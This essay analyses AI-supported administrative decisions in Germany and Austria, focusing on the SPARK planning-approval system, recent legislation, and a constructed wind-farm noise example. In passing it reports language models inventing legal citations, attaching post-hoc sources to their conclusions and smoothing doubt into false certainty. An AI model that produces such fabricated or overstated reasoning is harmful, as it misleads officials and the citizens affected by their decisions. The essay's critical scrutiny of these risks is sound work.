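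The reasons may also be partly invented. Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) point to software that cites rulings and statutes that do not exist. Their statement for the Austrian digital rights organisation epicenter.works, *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*, gives error rates of 17% to 33% for specialised legal systems, but these come from older models and are weak evidence about current ones. Their concern about plausible errors is less dated, because a wrong citation in a well-written paragraph is hard to spot.

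Officials can also give reasons that are not their real ones. An official who dislikes a project may write convincing reasons against it, and a court may never find out. But a judge can question an official, and an official who lies risks their career. The argument from judicial protection therefore rules out opaque machines for discretionary decisions and leaves bound decisions largely unaffected. It would be much weaker if researchers could reliably show that the reasons a model outputs are the ones that produced its result.

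### The case that nobody foresaw

Legislators grant discretion because they know they cannot anticipate everything. An authority that has discretion but does not use it acts unlawfully, even if another official might have reached the same result. Suppose a town's guideline allows four tables per café, and one owner asks for a fifth by the entrance because a regular guest uses an electric wheelchair that does not fit at the others. The official may refuse, but has to consider the request first.

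Older software could not do this because its form had no field for the wheelchair. A language model can read the owner's letter and suggest an exception, so the technical basis of the argument is weaker than it was when parliament passed § 35a. The remaining argument is that an exception also sets a precedent. The next café with a similar guest can demand equal treatment, so whoever grants the fifth table is also making a small policy decision for the town.

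This conflicts with the argument from democracy. Software with fixed rules is easy to trace back to the authority's will, but it cannot respond to circumstances nobody foresaw. A language model can respond to them, but it is much harder to show that the authority wanted the result. Improving a system in one respect tends to make it worse in the other. An official avoids the conflict by having both a mandate and the ability to notice the wheelchair. This is a good reason to keep discretion with people even if they are no more accurate than machines.

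For standard permits, the argument from individual justice justifies little more than § 24 VwVfG already requires, which is that cases can be moved from the automated procedure to an official. For planning approval, it implies that practically every case would have to be moved, because hardly any motorway project is standard.

### Dignity

Article 1 of the Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable. The Constitutional Court has often explained this with the legal scholar Günter Dürig's formula that the state must not turn a person into a mere object. Applied to administration, the argument is that a person whose case is processed only by a machine has not received the attention the state owes them, even if the result is correct.

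Taken strictly, this argument would rule out using machines for any decision that matters to someone. It is the only one of these arguments that better technology cannot weaken. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the Social Democrat Horst Arnold came close to it in the Bavarian parliament when he said that citizens need decisions made with understanding, not the results of a calculation. But the strict version is hard to reconcile with everyday administration. Tax offices issue assessments that no official has read, and few people feel degraded by a correct one. Some may prefer that no official reads about their medical expenses.

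Under a more moderate version of the dignity argument, people must be able to reach a human who can change the outcome, and the more is at stake, the easier this must be. An authority could meet this requirement by granting a right to human review after an automated decision. In approval procedures, the argument protects some parties more than others. The applicant is typically a company, which has no human dignity in the constitutional sense, while the farmer who loses a field and the family next to the planned plant have it.

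### The case for the machine

Supporters of automation compare machines with the officials who work in German authorities, many of whom are overloaded and short of colleagues. A permit that comes years late can do as much damage as a wrong refusal. Even Kneidinger and Lohninger, who want human control as the rule and full automation only in narrow exceptions, concede that AI could help authorities decide within a reasonable time and more consistently. Florian Herrmann, the head of the Bavarian state chancellery, argued in the same debate as Arnold that people are fallible too and make decisions that fail in court.

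Equal treatment, which Article 3 of the Basic Law guarantees, may even be a reason to let machines decide. Two officials in neighbouring offices can judge similar applications differently for years without anyone noticing, while software applies one standard to everybody. This argument is convincing for software with fixed rules but less so for language models, which can give different answers to the same input, as Kneidinger and Lohninger note. An authority can reduce the variation by freezing the model's version and settings, but two applications that differ only in their wording may still get different drafts.

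A faulty system can also harm everyone it processes, while an unfair official harms the people whose files arrive on that desk. In the Netherlands, according to Kneidinger and Lohninger, authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud on the basis of an automated system. About 26,000 families were affected, and the government resigned. In Denmark, a software error led to unlawful benefit cuts, which staff then had to review by hand. Dutch officials also worked on files that the system had flagged and did not stop the injustice, which weakens the Dutch case as evidence for keeping decisions with humans. An authority can also test a new program on ten thousand old cases before using it, which it cannot do with a new colleague.

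Finally, an official's signature can hide that the software in substance made the decision, and the official then takes the blame if it is wrong. Philipp Richter, who represented the data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate at the Hessian hearing, expected heavy caseloads and scarce staff to push officials into following AI suggestions quickly and largely unchecked. Julia Langhammer of the trade union federation DGB asked who would be liable if an AI error went unnoticed even though a human had the final say.

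Citizens may also be worse off when an official signs an AI draft than when the decision is fully automated. Lawmakers have started to attach safeguards to full automation, such as a notice that a machine decided and a right to a new decision by a person, but these usually don't apply to a signed AI draft. The strength of this objection depends on how often officials catch a system's mistakes, which researchers can measure.

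### Discretion exercised in advance

Supporters of automation also base an argument on guidelines that bind an authority's discretion, like the town's rule of four tables per café. The explanatory notes to the Austrian bill cite Denk (2019) and Mayrhofer and Parycek (2022) for the view that an authority may automate discretionary decisions if it can fix beforehand how it will use its discretion, for instance by ordinance or internal decree. On this view, people still exercise the discretion when they write the rule. According to the notes, this is feasible mainly for decisions with a simple structure, where officials can work out the possible groups of cases in advance.

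The Greens in the Hessian parliament included a version of the idea in their bill on AI in administration. The bill excluded discretionary decisions from full automation, except in groups of cases where the authority's own practice had already bound it so far that it had no real choice left. At the hearing, Peter Parycek of the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS, the co-author whom the Austrian notes cite, welcomed the exception as a gain in efficiency. Richter was sceptical, arguing that an authority normally has to establish in each individual case whether it has only one lawful option left.

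Ludwigs and Velling's distinction between general reasons and the peculiarities of one case helps here. Parycek's position is convincing where software can measure the criterion, such as the width of the pavement, and Richter is right where someone first has to judge whether anything about the café is unusual. Planning approval would gain little from such a rule in either case, because although an authority can standardise the conditions for construction noise, no guideline can determine when a bypass justifies the loss of a farm.

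### What legislators have chosen

In Germany, policy is moving towards more automation. In the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (Bund und Länder 2025), adopted on 4 December 2025, the federal chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments undertake to revise their procedure acts by the end of 2027 so that authorities can use AI more easily. The federal government is to create a rule, for example in § 35a, that permits automation unless a statute forbids it. Currently, automation is allowed only if a statute permits it. The measure does not mention discretion or weighing.

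Another measure in the programme would limit the objection procedure, from the end of 2027, to cases where a statute expressly requires it. If both measures become law, automated decisions will become more common and review by an official will become rarer, unless parliament creates a separate right to human review.

The Interior Ministry's November draft follows the permissive approach. According to Presse Augsburg, it would allow full automation where there is no reason for an official to work on the individual case, a test similar to the one in tax law. The exceptions include cases that require complex weighing, cases that seriously affect fundamental rights, and cases in which the applicant gives understandable reasons for wanting a closer examination. Authorities would need adequate controls, such as a risk management system, but the draft doesn't specify what form these should take.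 The ministry expects the whole reform of the VwVfG to save the administration €226 million a year at first and up to €460 million a year in the long run.

Such a rule would reduce the arguments for a human decision to a list of exceptions, and much would depend on who may invoke those exceptions. In the reported wording, it is the applicant who may request a closer examination. The neighbours of a planned wind farm are not applicants, although they often have the strongest reasons for wanting an official to look again.

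Bavaria's new act has no comparable list. The governing CSU and Free Voters passed it against the opposition's votes, and it opens all administrative procedures in principle to AI-supported discretionary decisions. Herrmann named simple building permits, funding and public procurement among the most sensible first uses. The Green politician Johannes Becher called the act a blank cheque, saying it contains neither restrictions nor the transparency that citizens need. He accepts AI in standard procedures but not in decisions that require experience and tact. Arnold predicted a large number of lawsuits that would only move the bureaucracy to the courts. The government side replied that it was proceeding cautiously, and Markus Saller of the Free Voters warned against defining and regulating the subject too tightly.

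#### The Hessian bill

The Greens' bill in Hesse was more detailed and treated decisions that AI prepares separately from decisions that AI makes. For prepared decisions, it required the official to check the result for plausibility. Richter supported distinguishing the two, because an authority that can become efficient by using AI only for preparation has no need to intrude further on people's rights. But he thought a plausibility check was enough only if AI did no more than compile the facts. If AI also applied the law to them or prepared a discretionary choice, he wanted stricter checks. In every case, he wanted the official to examine and document a list of specific points, so that nobody could simply tick a box.

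Under the bill, a person affected by a fully automated decision could file an "AI objection" (KI-Rüge) to demand that a human examine the case and decide again. The Greens took the idea from Schleswig-Holstein. According to Roßnagel, nobody there had used it in about two years, probably because the authorities were not yet issuing any decisions it applied to. That makes it hard to say how much work it would cause. Parycek expected very little work and referred to Austria's automatic family benefit, where very few people follow up on the decision. Marc Danneberg of the industry association Bitkom wanted tighter deadlines to prevent abuse.

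Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at TU Darmstadt, found the bill too cautious overall and thought it treated AI mainly as a risk. But he doubted that an algorithm could make complex decisions about values, though he said that remained to be seen. To handle a flood of objections, he suggested another AI system that estimates whether an objection will succeed. An authority would have to use it carefully, because letting AI filter objections before a human reviews them would defeat their purpose.

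#### Austria's law on fully automated decisions

Austria's administrative procedure law has so far required a human to approve every written decision. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, passed a bill that allows authorities to issue fully automated decisions (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). The three governing parties, ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS, voted for it, and the FPÖ and the Greens voted against it (Cornelißen, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, 2026). The upper house's consent was considered a formality, and the rules take effect once the government promulgates the law.

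The responsible state secretary, Alexander Pröll, assured the constitutional committee that the government meant only mass decisions, such as large numbers of similar funding applications. He expressly excluded individual building permits, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), and a ministry official added that AI would not evaluate evidence.

The bill sets a more flexible limit. A minister or another supreme authority determines by ordinance which matters qualify, and if it does not, the deciding authority can do so itself. The matter must be suitable in view of the facts, the legal questions and the state of the art. According to the Parlament Österreich notes, discretion and vague legal terms do not in themselves rule out automation. As the technology improves, more matters can therefore become suitable without a new act of parliament. In April, when the bill was still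 a ministry draft, Kneidinger and Lohninger criticised its limits as too vague and objected that parliament was leaving the choice of fields to ordinances.

In return, the bill attaches conditions that take up several of the constitutional arguments. The authority must be able to trace every decision back to its own will. According to the notes, approval of the system by an official, such as the head of the authority, is enough for software with fixed rules, but for machine learning the authority must also know enough about the system and its training data to make an informed prediction of its results, and must document a test phase. The system generally may not keep learning by itself, and it needs a new approval and a new test when the law changes. Officials must also check samples of the finished decisions and be able to stop the process where that is technically possible.

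An automated decision states that a machine issued it. Any party to the procedure can object without giving reasons, and the decision then lapses and a human has to decide. A single neighbour with party status could therefore cancel an automated wind farm permit with a short letter, so authorities have little incentive to automate contested approvals even if an ordinance allowed it.

According to the notes, a decision drafted by software is a human one under the ordinary rules if an official comprehensively checks its content and then confirms it. If nobody checks and confirms the content before it goes out, the decision is fully automated, even if officials occasionally check samples. On this definition, an Austrian official who released fifty permits without opening them would be issuing fifty fully automated decisions. If no ordinance or other law allowed automation for that type of permit,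 none of them would take legal effect.

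## How an AI system prepares an approval, step by step

An official who signs a draft from a machine has made the decision only if they could have decided otherwise. That depends partly on the earlier steps, in which the software picks facts from the file, selects legal rules and proposes a result. In *Zum KI-gestützten Assistenzsystem zur Unterstützung und Beschleunigung von Planungs- und Genehmigungsverfahren („SPARK“)*, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026) asked the federal government on behalf of the AfD group in the Bundestag where an official routinely steps in when an authority uses SPARK, and which steps the software completes on its own.

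SPARK's source code is public, and its developers have described what it does. But Stefan Kaufmann, a specialist in open data and digital administration, said in the netzpolitik.org interview *Das sind Annahmen, die sich schwer belegen lassen* that there is no documentation of the system as a whole, so some details of how the modules work are hard to establish.

### One project, two systems

The BMDS commissioned SPARK through an innovation partnership, a form of public procurement in which the buyer pays suppliers to develop a product that nobody sells yet and can then purchase it. The federal Climate and Transformation Fund financed it. The consultancy PwC built SPARK Workflow with the planning lawyers of PwC Legal and several technology companies. A team of six partners led by the IT company Capgemini built SPARK API, according to Capgemini's *BMDS fast tracks major infrastructure projects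 across Germany*. The blog post *SPARK* calls the two systems competitors, and their functions overlap almost completely. Both process documents, check applications, sort objections, assess the legal position and draft decisions.

SPARK Workflow and SPARK API differ mainly in how they fit into an authority's existing IT. SPARK Workflow takes officials through the whole procedure on its own screens, although an authority can also use single modules. SPARK API is a set of services that other programs call in the background, so an authority can keep the software its staff already know. The screens that come with SPARK API are optional. Officials at two authorities can therefore see quite different screens while using the same services.

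The pilots differ in how the AI software fits with each authority's own systems, according to BMDS's *SPARK* (2026), a set of slides from March. In Hamburg, PwC's prototype for hydrogen pipelines has been connected to the city's planning platform, DiPlanung, since November 2025. North Rhine-Westphalia was to move Capgemini's prototype for industrial plants completely into its own platform, KoPla. The Federal Trunk Road Authority (Fernstraßen-Bundesamt) had no specialist software for approving roads, so PwC's prototype is a new system there. The ministry counts more than 300 kinds of planning and approval procedure in Germany and wants to extend the software to many of them from 2027.

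The project took eight months, according to Hardwareluxx's *Optimierte Verwaltungsprozesse*. The ministry published the first modules in April 2026 and the complete SPARK Workflow in mid-June. SPARK Workflow and SPARK API are both on openCode, the German administration's platform for sharing source code, which lists them as beta. openCode's *SPARK Workflow* (2026) gives the version as 0.3.1, updated on 20 November 2026, and openCode's *SPARK API* gives version 0.2.0, updated in July. By September, SPARK Workflow had cost about €3.28 million, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *„SPARK“-Entwicklung kostet bislang rund 3,28 Millionen Euro* (2026).

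Before an authority can use the code, each operator has to set access rights, protect the data and carry out a security review. *Public Money, Public Code*, published by heise online, reported that the April release contained no security configuration for real use, according to the release's documentation.

The authority also has to choose a language model. The modules that heise online described can connect to commercial models or to ones that an authority runs itself. SPARK API likewise works with finished models, which an authority can replace. This avoids dependence on one supplier, but it also means that one can infer little about the quality of a particular draft from the fact that it was made with SPARK. An authority that changes the model may get different results from the same file and would have to test the system again. The ministry also requires continuous learning from user feedback.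 Since SPARK API's developers do not train models, they would have to use feedback to improve the instructions, the legal data or the choice of model.

### From documents to facts

According to Kaufmann, SPARK Workflow first converts the Word documents, PDFs and PowerPoint slides in an application into Markdown, a simple text format that marks headings and tables with ordinary characters. It then passes the content piece by piece to language models, together with fixed prompts, instructions that the developers wrote in advance. From a wind farm application, a step like this could extract the applicant's name, the coordinates of each turbine, the hub height and the noise forecast for every house nearby.

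The interface shows the official the extracted information, marked as an AI result, with references to where it comes from. According to *Impulsvortrag BMDS*, a talk by the project's leader (Lehmann, 2026), officials can also inspect and change every step the AI has taken. Correcting a wrong hub height at this stage is easy and prevents errors in everything that depends on it.

Converting the files can introduce serious errors. In a PDF, a table is often just text at certain positions on a page. If one cell covers six rows, the conversion may assign its content to the first row and leave the other five empty. A footnote saying that a noise value applies only to a quieter operating mode can end up far from that value. Drawings also contain much of the important information in a planning file. For example, a line on a map shows whose field a road will cross. Kaufmann also mentions technical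 problems with files that have the same name. This is not rare, since a sponsor who corrects a report may well send the new version under the old name.

He would prefer applicants to submit structured data. A program could then process it by fixed rules and return the same result every time, which a language model does not guarantee. This makes sense for noise forecasts, because consultants already calculate them with software and then convert the results to PDF. It would help much less with an ecologist's description of a wet meadow or a letter from a resident.

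Omissions are the hardest mistakes to notice. An official can compare a wrong number with the source, but has nothing on the screen to compare when the software fails to extract a fact.

### Whether the file is complete and consistent

SPARK Workflow treats formal and substantive completeness as separate checks. The formal check establishes whether the required documents are there. The software needs a list of the documents required for the type of procedure, and it has to recognise them whatever the applicant has named them. The official receives a list of documents that seem to be missing and decides what to request.

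If the software wrongly reports a document as missing, the result is usually no worse than an unnecessary email. Accepting a document that only looks right, such as a noise report for an earlier layout with two turbines when the current one has three, is worse because the authority may not discover the gap until months later, after it has consulted the public. In planning approval, no statute fixes the list of required documents, so somebody has to decide what belongs on it for each kind of project and probably adjust it for unusual ones.

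The substantive check examines the content of the documents. A noise report may be present and signed but leave out a farmhouse or turbines that a neighbouring company already operates. To find such gaps, the software has to compare the report with other parts of the file and with the legal requirements for noise reports. If the software notes that the farmhouse is missing, an official still has to judge whether this matters. It might not if the house is farther away than others where the noise is well below the limit.

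In a plausibility check, the AI looks for contradictions between documents. For example, a wind turbine's hub height could be 164 metres in the noise report and 169 metres in the landscape plan because the manufacturer changed the model in between. According to *SPARK, the AI for public authorities* (2026), a press release by Materna, one of the companies in PwC's consortium, officials previously had to find such inconsistencies by hand in hundreds of pages. This is probably where AI helps most with the least risk, because people are bad at comparing one number across forty documents, but an official can open the two pages and confirm a contradiction within a minute.

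But a file can be consistent and still wrong. If the applicant's project description gives the wrong hub height and every consultant has copied it, all forty documents agree. The software also cannot tell from the documents whether there is a red kite's nest in the wood.

When corrected documents arrive, the system has to replace the facts from the old version and repeat every check that used them. Hardwareluxx mentions functions for handling late submissions and giving an overview of the procedure. These functions matter because the file for a large project changes for years.

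### From a statute to a list of questions

German law students learn to solve a case in a set order. In slides for a course on AI tools, the law professor Borges (2026) lists the steps: take in the facts, identify the legal questions that matter, find the relevant norms, examine those norms and write up the result as a legal opinion. Examining a norm means working out its conditions, interpreting them and deciding whether the facts meet them, a step lawyers call subsumption. Lehmann describes the AI's functions in nearly the same order: establishing the facts, finding norms, splitting them into conditions and proposing a reasoned draft decision.

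This method suits software because many legal norms have a regular structure, in which certain conditions lead to a certain consequence. In § 6 of the BImSchG, for example, the consequence is the permit, and the conditions are that the plant meets the operator's legal duties and that no other public-law rules stand in the way. SPARK Workflow imports such norms from legal databases. According to PwC Legal's *SPARK Workflow* (2026), AI then classifies them, extracts their conditions and sorts their consequences into categories. A data model connects the results with the facts of the case. Officials from a federal planning approval authority helped to design the sequences of legal checks, so the software does not have to work out the order of questions for each file.

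Sorting legal consequences into categories is delicate. German statutes usually signal a duty with "must" or "is to", a normal outcome with exceptions with "shall" (soll), and discretion with "may" (kann). If the software classifies a "may" as a "must", it treats a discretionary decision as a bound one. The rest of its reasoning can still be coherent, so the official may never learn that there was a choice.

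SPARK API stores the law in a knowledge graph, which is a network of entries and the connections between them. Its entries include norms, the evidence needed to show that a condition is met, and possible decisions. The system combines this graph with retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that gives a language model relevant texts to work from so that it does not rely only on what it absorbed in training. It uses three kinds of model for this:

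- An embedding model converts passages of text into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers and the software can find them.
- A reranker sorts the passages it finds by how well they fit the question.
- A language model writes the answer on the basis of the best ones.

In law, searching by similarity alone can miss the decisive rule, because the rule may use quite different words from the question. Graph connections can help the software find it. To assess the noise from a wind farm, for instance, the software has to go from § 6 BImSchG to the operator's duties in § 5, which forbids harmful environmental effects. The word "harmful" leads to the official noise guideline, TA Lärm. Its limits depend on the type of area, which is determined by the local development plan. Comparing the forecast with the limit is then easy. Öffentliche IT's *Recht Digital* similarly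 notes, about automated law in general, that the challenge does not lie in executing given rules.

The graph is only as complete as its sources. openCode lists two, the federal legal information system NeuRIS and the website Gesetze im Internet (GII). GII publishes federal statutes and ordinances but not administrative regulations such as TA Lärm. A graph filled from GII alone would therefore contain the statutory term "harmful" but not the rules for deciding when noise is harmful. The graph also needs sources for state law, municipal development plans and the many conditions that courts have added but no statute contains.

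SPARK API's graph keeps track of different versions of the law. The Infrastructure Future Act has made this more important, because an older version can still govern a procedure after a cut-off date or under the transitional rules. Software that always uses the latest text would get such cases wrong.

Officials see a proposed result with reasons. No software can provide the "legally certain" interpretation that Lehmann's slides promise, because the courts have the last word on what a norm means. But a system like SPARK can set out each condition separately, with the fact that is supposed to meet it. This makes the proposal much easier to check than a single paragraph of legal prose. An official who is satisfied with eleven of twelve conditions can then concentrate on the remaining one.

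### Sorting the objections

Large projects attract hundreds of letters from residents, associations and other authorities, and many of them raise the same points. SPARK Workflow splits each letter into separate arguments and lists them for the official to work through. This makes it harder to leave an unresolved objection out of the decision.

Splitting a letter into separate arguments can destroy its meaning. Suppose a farmer writes that he could cope with losing the field or the access track, but not both. Taken separately, each loss looks bearable, and the sponsor can answer each with a standard paragraph about compensation without addressing the farmer's point that losing both would end the farm. Letters from other authorities carry a similar risk. A water authority might have no objections provided that the road drains into a sealed basin. If software stores the agreement and the condition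 as separate items, the authority could appear to have agreed to a road without the basin.

A program can also easily go wrong by marking everything that arrived after the deadline as excluded. This is mostly right for private objections, but opinions from other public bodies are sometimes valid even when late. An official who never opens the folder of late letters would miss any that still count.

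### The draft decision

In the last step, the software uses the authority's template to combine the legal assessment and the replies to objections into a draft decision with reasons. The official can edit or reject the draft. Authorities can configure the templates, so the draft should look much like the decisions their staff write themselves.

The ministry requires the system to present its recommendations in judgment style (Urteilsstil). German lawyers distinguish this from the style of a legal opinion (Gutachtenstil), which Borges's students practise. An opinion begins with a question, such as whether the wind farm could cause harmful noise, and works towards an answer, while a judgment begins with the answer and then justifies it. Finished permits use judgment style, which saves the reader time. Its drawback is that officials who are still supposed to make up their minds learn the proposed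 result before they see any reason for or against it.

Fluent wording can also hide doubt. An ecologist may write that the birds will probably accept the replacement meadow if the farmer mows it late. A smoother draft can turn this into "the replacement meadow ensures that the population survives", which reads better but claims more than the ecologist did.

If an official corrects a fact after the software has written the draft, every passage that depends on it has to change too. That could include the section on noise, two of the permit's conditions and the reply to a neighbour's objection. Any passage left unchanged would contradict the rest of the draft, and a neighbour's lawyer would probably notice.

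### A constructed example: the wrong type of area

The wind farm in this example is invented, while the limits are those of TA Lärm. A company wants to build new turbines near a village where several older ones already stand. Its consultant has calculated the noise at the nearest houses at night. Outside the bedroom window of one family, the old turbines cause 38 dB(A), which are decibels adjusted to human hearing, and the new turbines would cause 40 dB(A). Decibels follow a logarithmic scale, so the consultant cannot simply add them:

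total = 10 × log₁₀(10^3.8 + 10^4.0) ≈ 42 dB(A)

TA Lärm sets noise limits for the night, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., which apply to the loudest full hour. The limit is 50 dB(A) in commercial areas, 45 in village and mixed areas, 40 in general residential areas and 35 in purely residential ones. The development plan (Bebauungsplan), a binding municipal plan for individual streets and plots, determines the type of area. Without such a plan, the authority has to judge how much protection the area needs.

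The consultant classified the house as being in a village area, based on the municipality's land-use plan. That plan covers the whole municipality in much less detail than a development plan and shows this edge of the village as mixed building land. But a development plan from 1997, which is in the file as a scan in the annex to a different report, designates the street as a general residential area.

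The software extracts "village area" from page 37 of the noise report. It finds the right guideline, picks the right limit for a village area and compares the numbers correctly.

| | With "village area" (wrong) | With "general residential area" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time limit | 45 dB(A) | 40 dB(A) |
| Forecast for the house | 42 dB(A) | 42 dB(A) |
| Result | Limit met, 3 dB(A) to spare | Limit exceeded by 2 dB(A) |
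| Draft decision | Permit without restrictions at night | Permit only with quieter operation at night, or refusal |

If the mistake remains, the family has to sleep with more noise than the guideline allows. With the right classification, the official would normally look for a condition that brings the total down to 40 dB(A). The new turbines would then have to run quietly enough at night to cause less than 36 dB(A) at the house. TA Lärm also contains an exception under which the authority should not refuse a permit because of existing noise if the total permanently exceeds the limit by no more than 1 dB(A). If it applies, about 38 dB(A) from the new turbines would be enough. Software that overlooked this exception would make the opposite mistake and draft a condition that reduces the company's electricity output for no legal reason.

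#### What a reference proves

openCode states that specific references support SPARK Workflow's suggestions. In the example, an official who follows the reference for the type of area arrives at page 37 and finds the words "village area" there. The reference is genuine and the classification is still wrong.

References make it easy to catch the software's reading mistakes. If the consultant had written "general residential area" and the conversion had moved the entry to another row of the table, the official would see the error by looking at the page. References also protect against invented sources, as long as the official opens them. Opening a reference to a legal norm shows whether the norm exists and what it says.

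None of this proves that the consultant was right, that the report is the latest version or that no other document in the file contradicts it. A reference also cannot show that a different norm should have applied. It does not prove that the passage led to the suggestion, because a language model can add a suitable source to a conclusion it would have produced anyway.

To find the mistake, the official has to ask where the consultant got the classification, and nothing on page 37 would prompt that question. A colleague who knows the village might notice the mistake at once. The software could also find it if it had a rule for comparing every area type in a noise report with the development plan, and if the plan were machine-readable. This is a good reason to collect the mistakes officials discover and turn them into new checks.

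### How preparation steers the decision

In the example, the official is free to refuse the permit. The draft still influences the decision, because it shows the official a limit that has been met and so gives them no reason to refuse. Software can influence a decision in this way at several points, even though the official makes it.

Selecting the facts is probably the step that influences the decision most. The system extracts information that somebody expected to need. A person who reads the whole ecological report may notice that the surveyor counted bats during an unusually cold week, even though no checklist has a field for the weather. An official who works only with the extracted facts will not learn this and will base an otherwise correct assessment on an unreliable survey.

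The selection of norms steers the decision in a similar way, and some of it happens before any application arrives. PwC Legal explains that authorities can configure which points the review concentrates on. An authority that chooses noise and protected species may get less thorough results on historic monuments in every later case. Before AI, the head of a department might have made this choice in a written instruction to staff. It would be unfortunate if an IT project team now made it during installation, because the democratic argument for keeping decisions with officials requires someone answerable to have made it.

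The proposed wording matters because an official who disagrees with the draft has to formulate their own reasons, often under time pressure, while agreeing takes little effort. Finding out how often officials actually follow wrong suggestions requires experiments.

The system influences officials most directly when they exercise discretion. The ministry's requirements include "discretion guides" (Ermessensleitfäden), notes about risks, comparisons with other cases and help with writing the reasons for a decision. Lehmann's slides add a "visualisation of discretion" (Ermessensvisualisierung). The ministry does not explain in the slides what these look like, and their influence depends heavily on their design.

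To protect bats at a wind farm, an authority could order the turbines to stop on warm, still nights from the start, or it could allow them to run with a milder restriction and adjust it after two years of measurements. A guide that shows both options, with typical reasons for each and the choices made in earlier permits, would help an inexperienced official and make similar conditions for similar wind farms more likely. But the official may overlook a lawful option that the guide leaves out, and if the software selects which earlier cases count as similar, it also determines which precedents the official sees.

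If notes about risks warn mainly of lawsuits, they will tend to favour whoever is most likely to sue. Wind companies and environmental associations have experienced lawyers, but a family living beside the planned site may not. An official who always picks the option with the fewest warnings would then give the family's interests less weight without deciding to.

In planning approval, preparing such a guide would come close to weighing the interests. Software can usefully list the interests that each route affects and show where they appear in the file. If it also scored them, with a lapwing meadow at seven points and a farm at five, it would be proposing how much each interest should count. A guide that lists the interests and leaves their ranking to the official would steer the decision much less than one that opens with a preferred route. The requirement to present recommendations in judgment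 style, which puts the result first, favors opening with the preferred route.

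## What the official must still do, and what courts check

An authority may work from a discretion guide or a finished draft, even one that puts the preferred result first. German administrative law has no rule on how an official must check a draft. The authority as a whole has long-standing duties to establish the facts, hear the people affected, give its reasons, use its discretion properly, weigh the interests and keep a file. If someone sues, judges examine whether it met these duties.

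Few sources connect these duties with AI. One parliamentary question in the Bundestag lists most of them as tests for AI-supported decisions and asks whether the federal government has criteria beyond general references to the law. Answering another Bundestag question, the government said that content and responsibility lie with the human when AI is used at work. That answer concerns speeches, articles and general office work, and it doesn't explain what a person has to do to be responsible for a text that software wrote. *Von der Digitalisierung zur Automatisierung des Verwaltungsverfahrens* (Parycek and Siegel 2024) goes through the duties of the VwVfG one at a time, but its chapter on planning approval covers notices, documents, objections and the discussion meeting. Applying the duties to AI drafts of approvals therefore mostly means reasoning from general rules, and courts may disagree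 on some points.

In planning approval, the closest rule to a duty to think is § 69(1) VwVfG, which requires the authority to assess the overall result of the procedure before deciding. The adopted text of the Infrastructure Future Act (Bundesrat 2026) keeps this rule but loosens the formalities around it. The authority should issue the approval electronically and may now use its electronic seal instead of a signature. The chair of the discussion meeting no longer has to sign the minutes either. Because a seal belongs to an organisation rather than a person, a finished approval may not show who adopted it, so the file must show this instead.

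### Establishing the facts

§ 24 VwVfG requires the authority to investigate the facts, including those that favour the objectors, but it decides what to investigate and how thoroughly. Most facts about a motorway or a wind farm come from reports that the sponsor has paid for. Courts accept this as long as the authority examines the reports critically and asks for more information where they are incomplete or contradict each other.

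Software can do much of this reading by comparing the reports, listing the gaps and finding the page where a number changes. But the official has to decide whether the investigation is sufficient. If a resident writes about a spring that appears only in wet years, the official must decide whether to send a hydrologist, even if the software finds that the documents are consistent.

How a court treats a mistake depends on the kind of decision. With a bound decision, judges establish the facts themselves and compare the result with the law. In the wind farm example with the wrong type of area, they would look at the development plan and find that the permit allows too much noise. It would hardly matter whether the official had checked the consultant's classification. An official who read nothing but happened to be right would still have issued a lawful permit, as far as the facts are concerned.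 So § 24 does little to enforce diligence in bound decisions.

When an authority exercises discretion or weighs interests, a decision based on wrong or incomplete facts is flawed even if the correct facts could have justified the same outcome. If the missing investigations are extensive, a court can also annul an administrative act without ruling on the merits, but only within six months of receiving the file.

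Judges generally do not search for mistakes that nobody has mentioned. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Siebten Gesetzes zur Änderung der Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung und anderer Gesetze* (2026), a government bill from September, would write this into the Code of Administrative Court Procedure (Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung, VwGO). A court would not have to investigate further unless the parties' submissions or other concrete signs gave it reason to. Courts would also normally have to reject evidence submitted after a deadline without a good excuse, even if accepting it would not delay the case. The government wants these rules to apply from January 2027.

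For federal roads, claimants must state their facts and evidence within ten weeks of filing the lawsuit, according to the government's bill for the Infrastructure Future Act. That leaves a family little time to discover that a program assigned a noise value to the wrong operating mode. To find the error, the family would have to study the underlying reports, because the approval itself would look consistent.

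### Hearing the people affected

Before an authority issues an administrative act that interferes with someone's rights, § 28 VwVfG requires it to let that person comment on the relevant facts. The authority must then take note of the comments and seriously consider them. For planning approval, the public participation procedure replaces this individual hearing.

The 1976 exceptions in §§ 28 and 39 relax the duties to hear people and give reasons when an authority uses automatic devices. Parliament had in mind computers that produced thousands of similar notices, and both exceptions depend on the circumstances of the individual case. Their wording could cover a permit condition drafted by a language model, but an order that makes one factory install a new filter is not a mass notice just because software wrote the first draft. An authority that skipped the hearing because it had used AI would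 probably lose that argument in court.

People have a right to comment on the facts, but neither provision gives them a right to comment on the draft itself or to learn which program wrote it. If the software has classified a farmhouse as uninhabited from an aerial photograph, and the authority wants to rely on this, the authority has to give the owner a chance to reply.

In planning approval, AI can help the authority hear everyone affected. If the sponsor changes the plan during the procedure, the authority must inform those whom the change affects for the first time or more strongly than before, and give them two weeks to respond. A program can compare the old and new land lists in minutes. If it misses a plot because the owner's name is spelled differently, that owner may never hear of the change. An official should therefore check the list against the map.

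Sorting objections also involves legal judgements that are easy to miss. If software classifies a letter as having no legal weight, the letter gets half a sentence in a summary. An official has to make that classification, or at least read the letters in that group. Deciding whether to hold the discussion meeting, which is now optional, involves a similar judgement. An official who decides against a meeting after reading only an AI summary of 600 letters is relying on the software's assessment of how serious the objections are.

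Under § 45 VwVfG, an authority can usually make up for a missed hearing by hearing the person later, even during the lawsuit, until the last court that examines facts has finished. For the later hearing to count, the authority must reconsider the decision and not merely defend it.

### Reasons that were the real reasons

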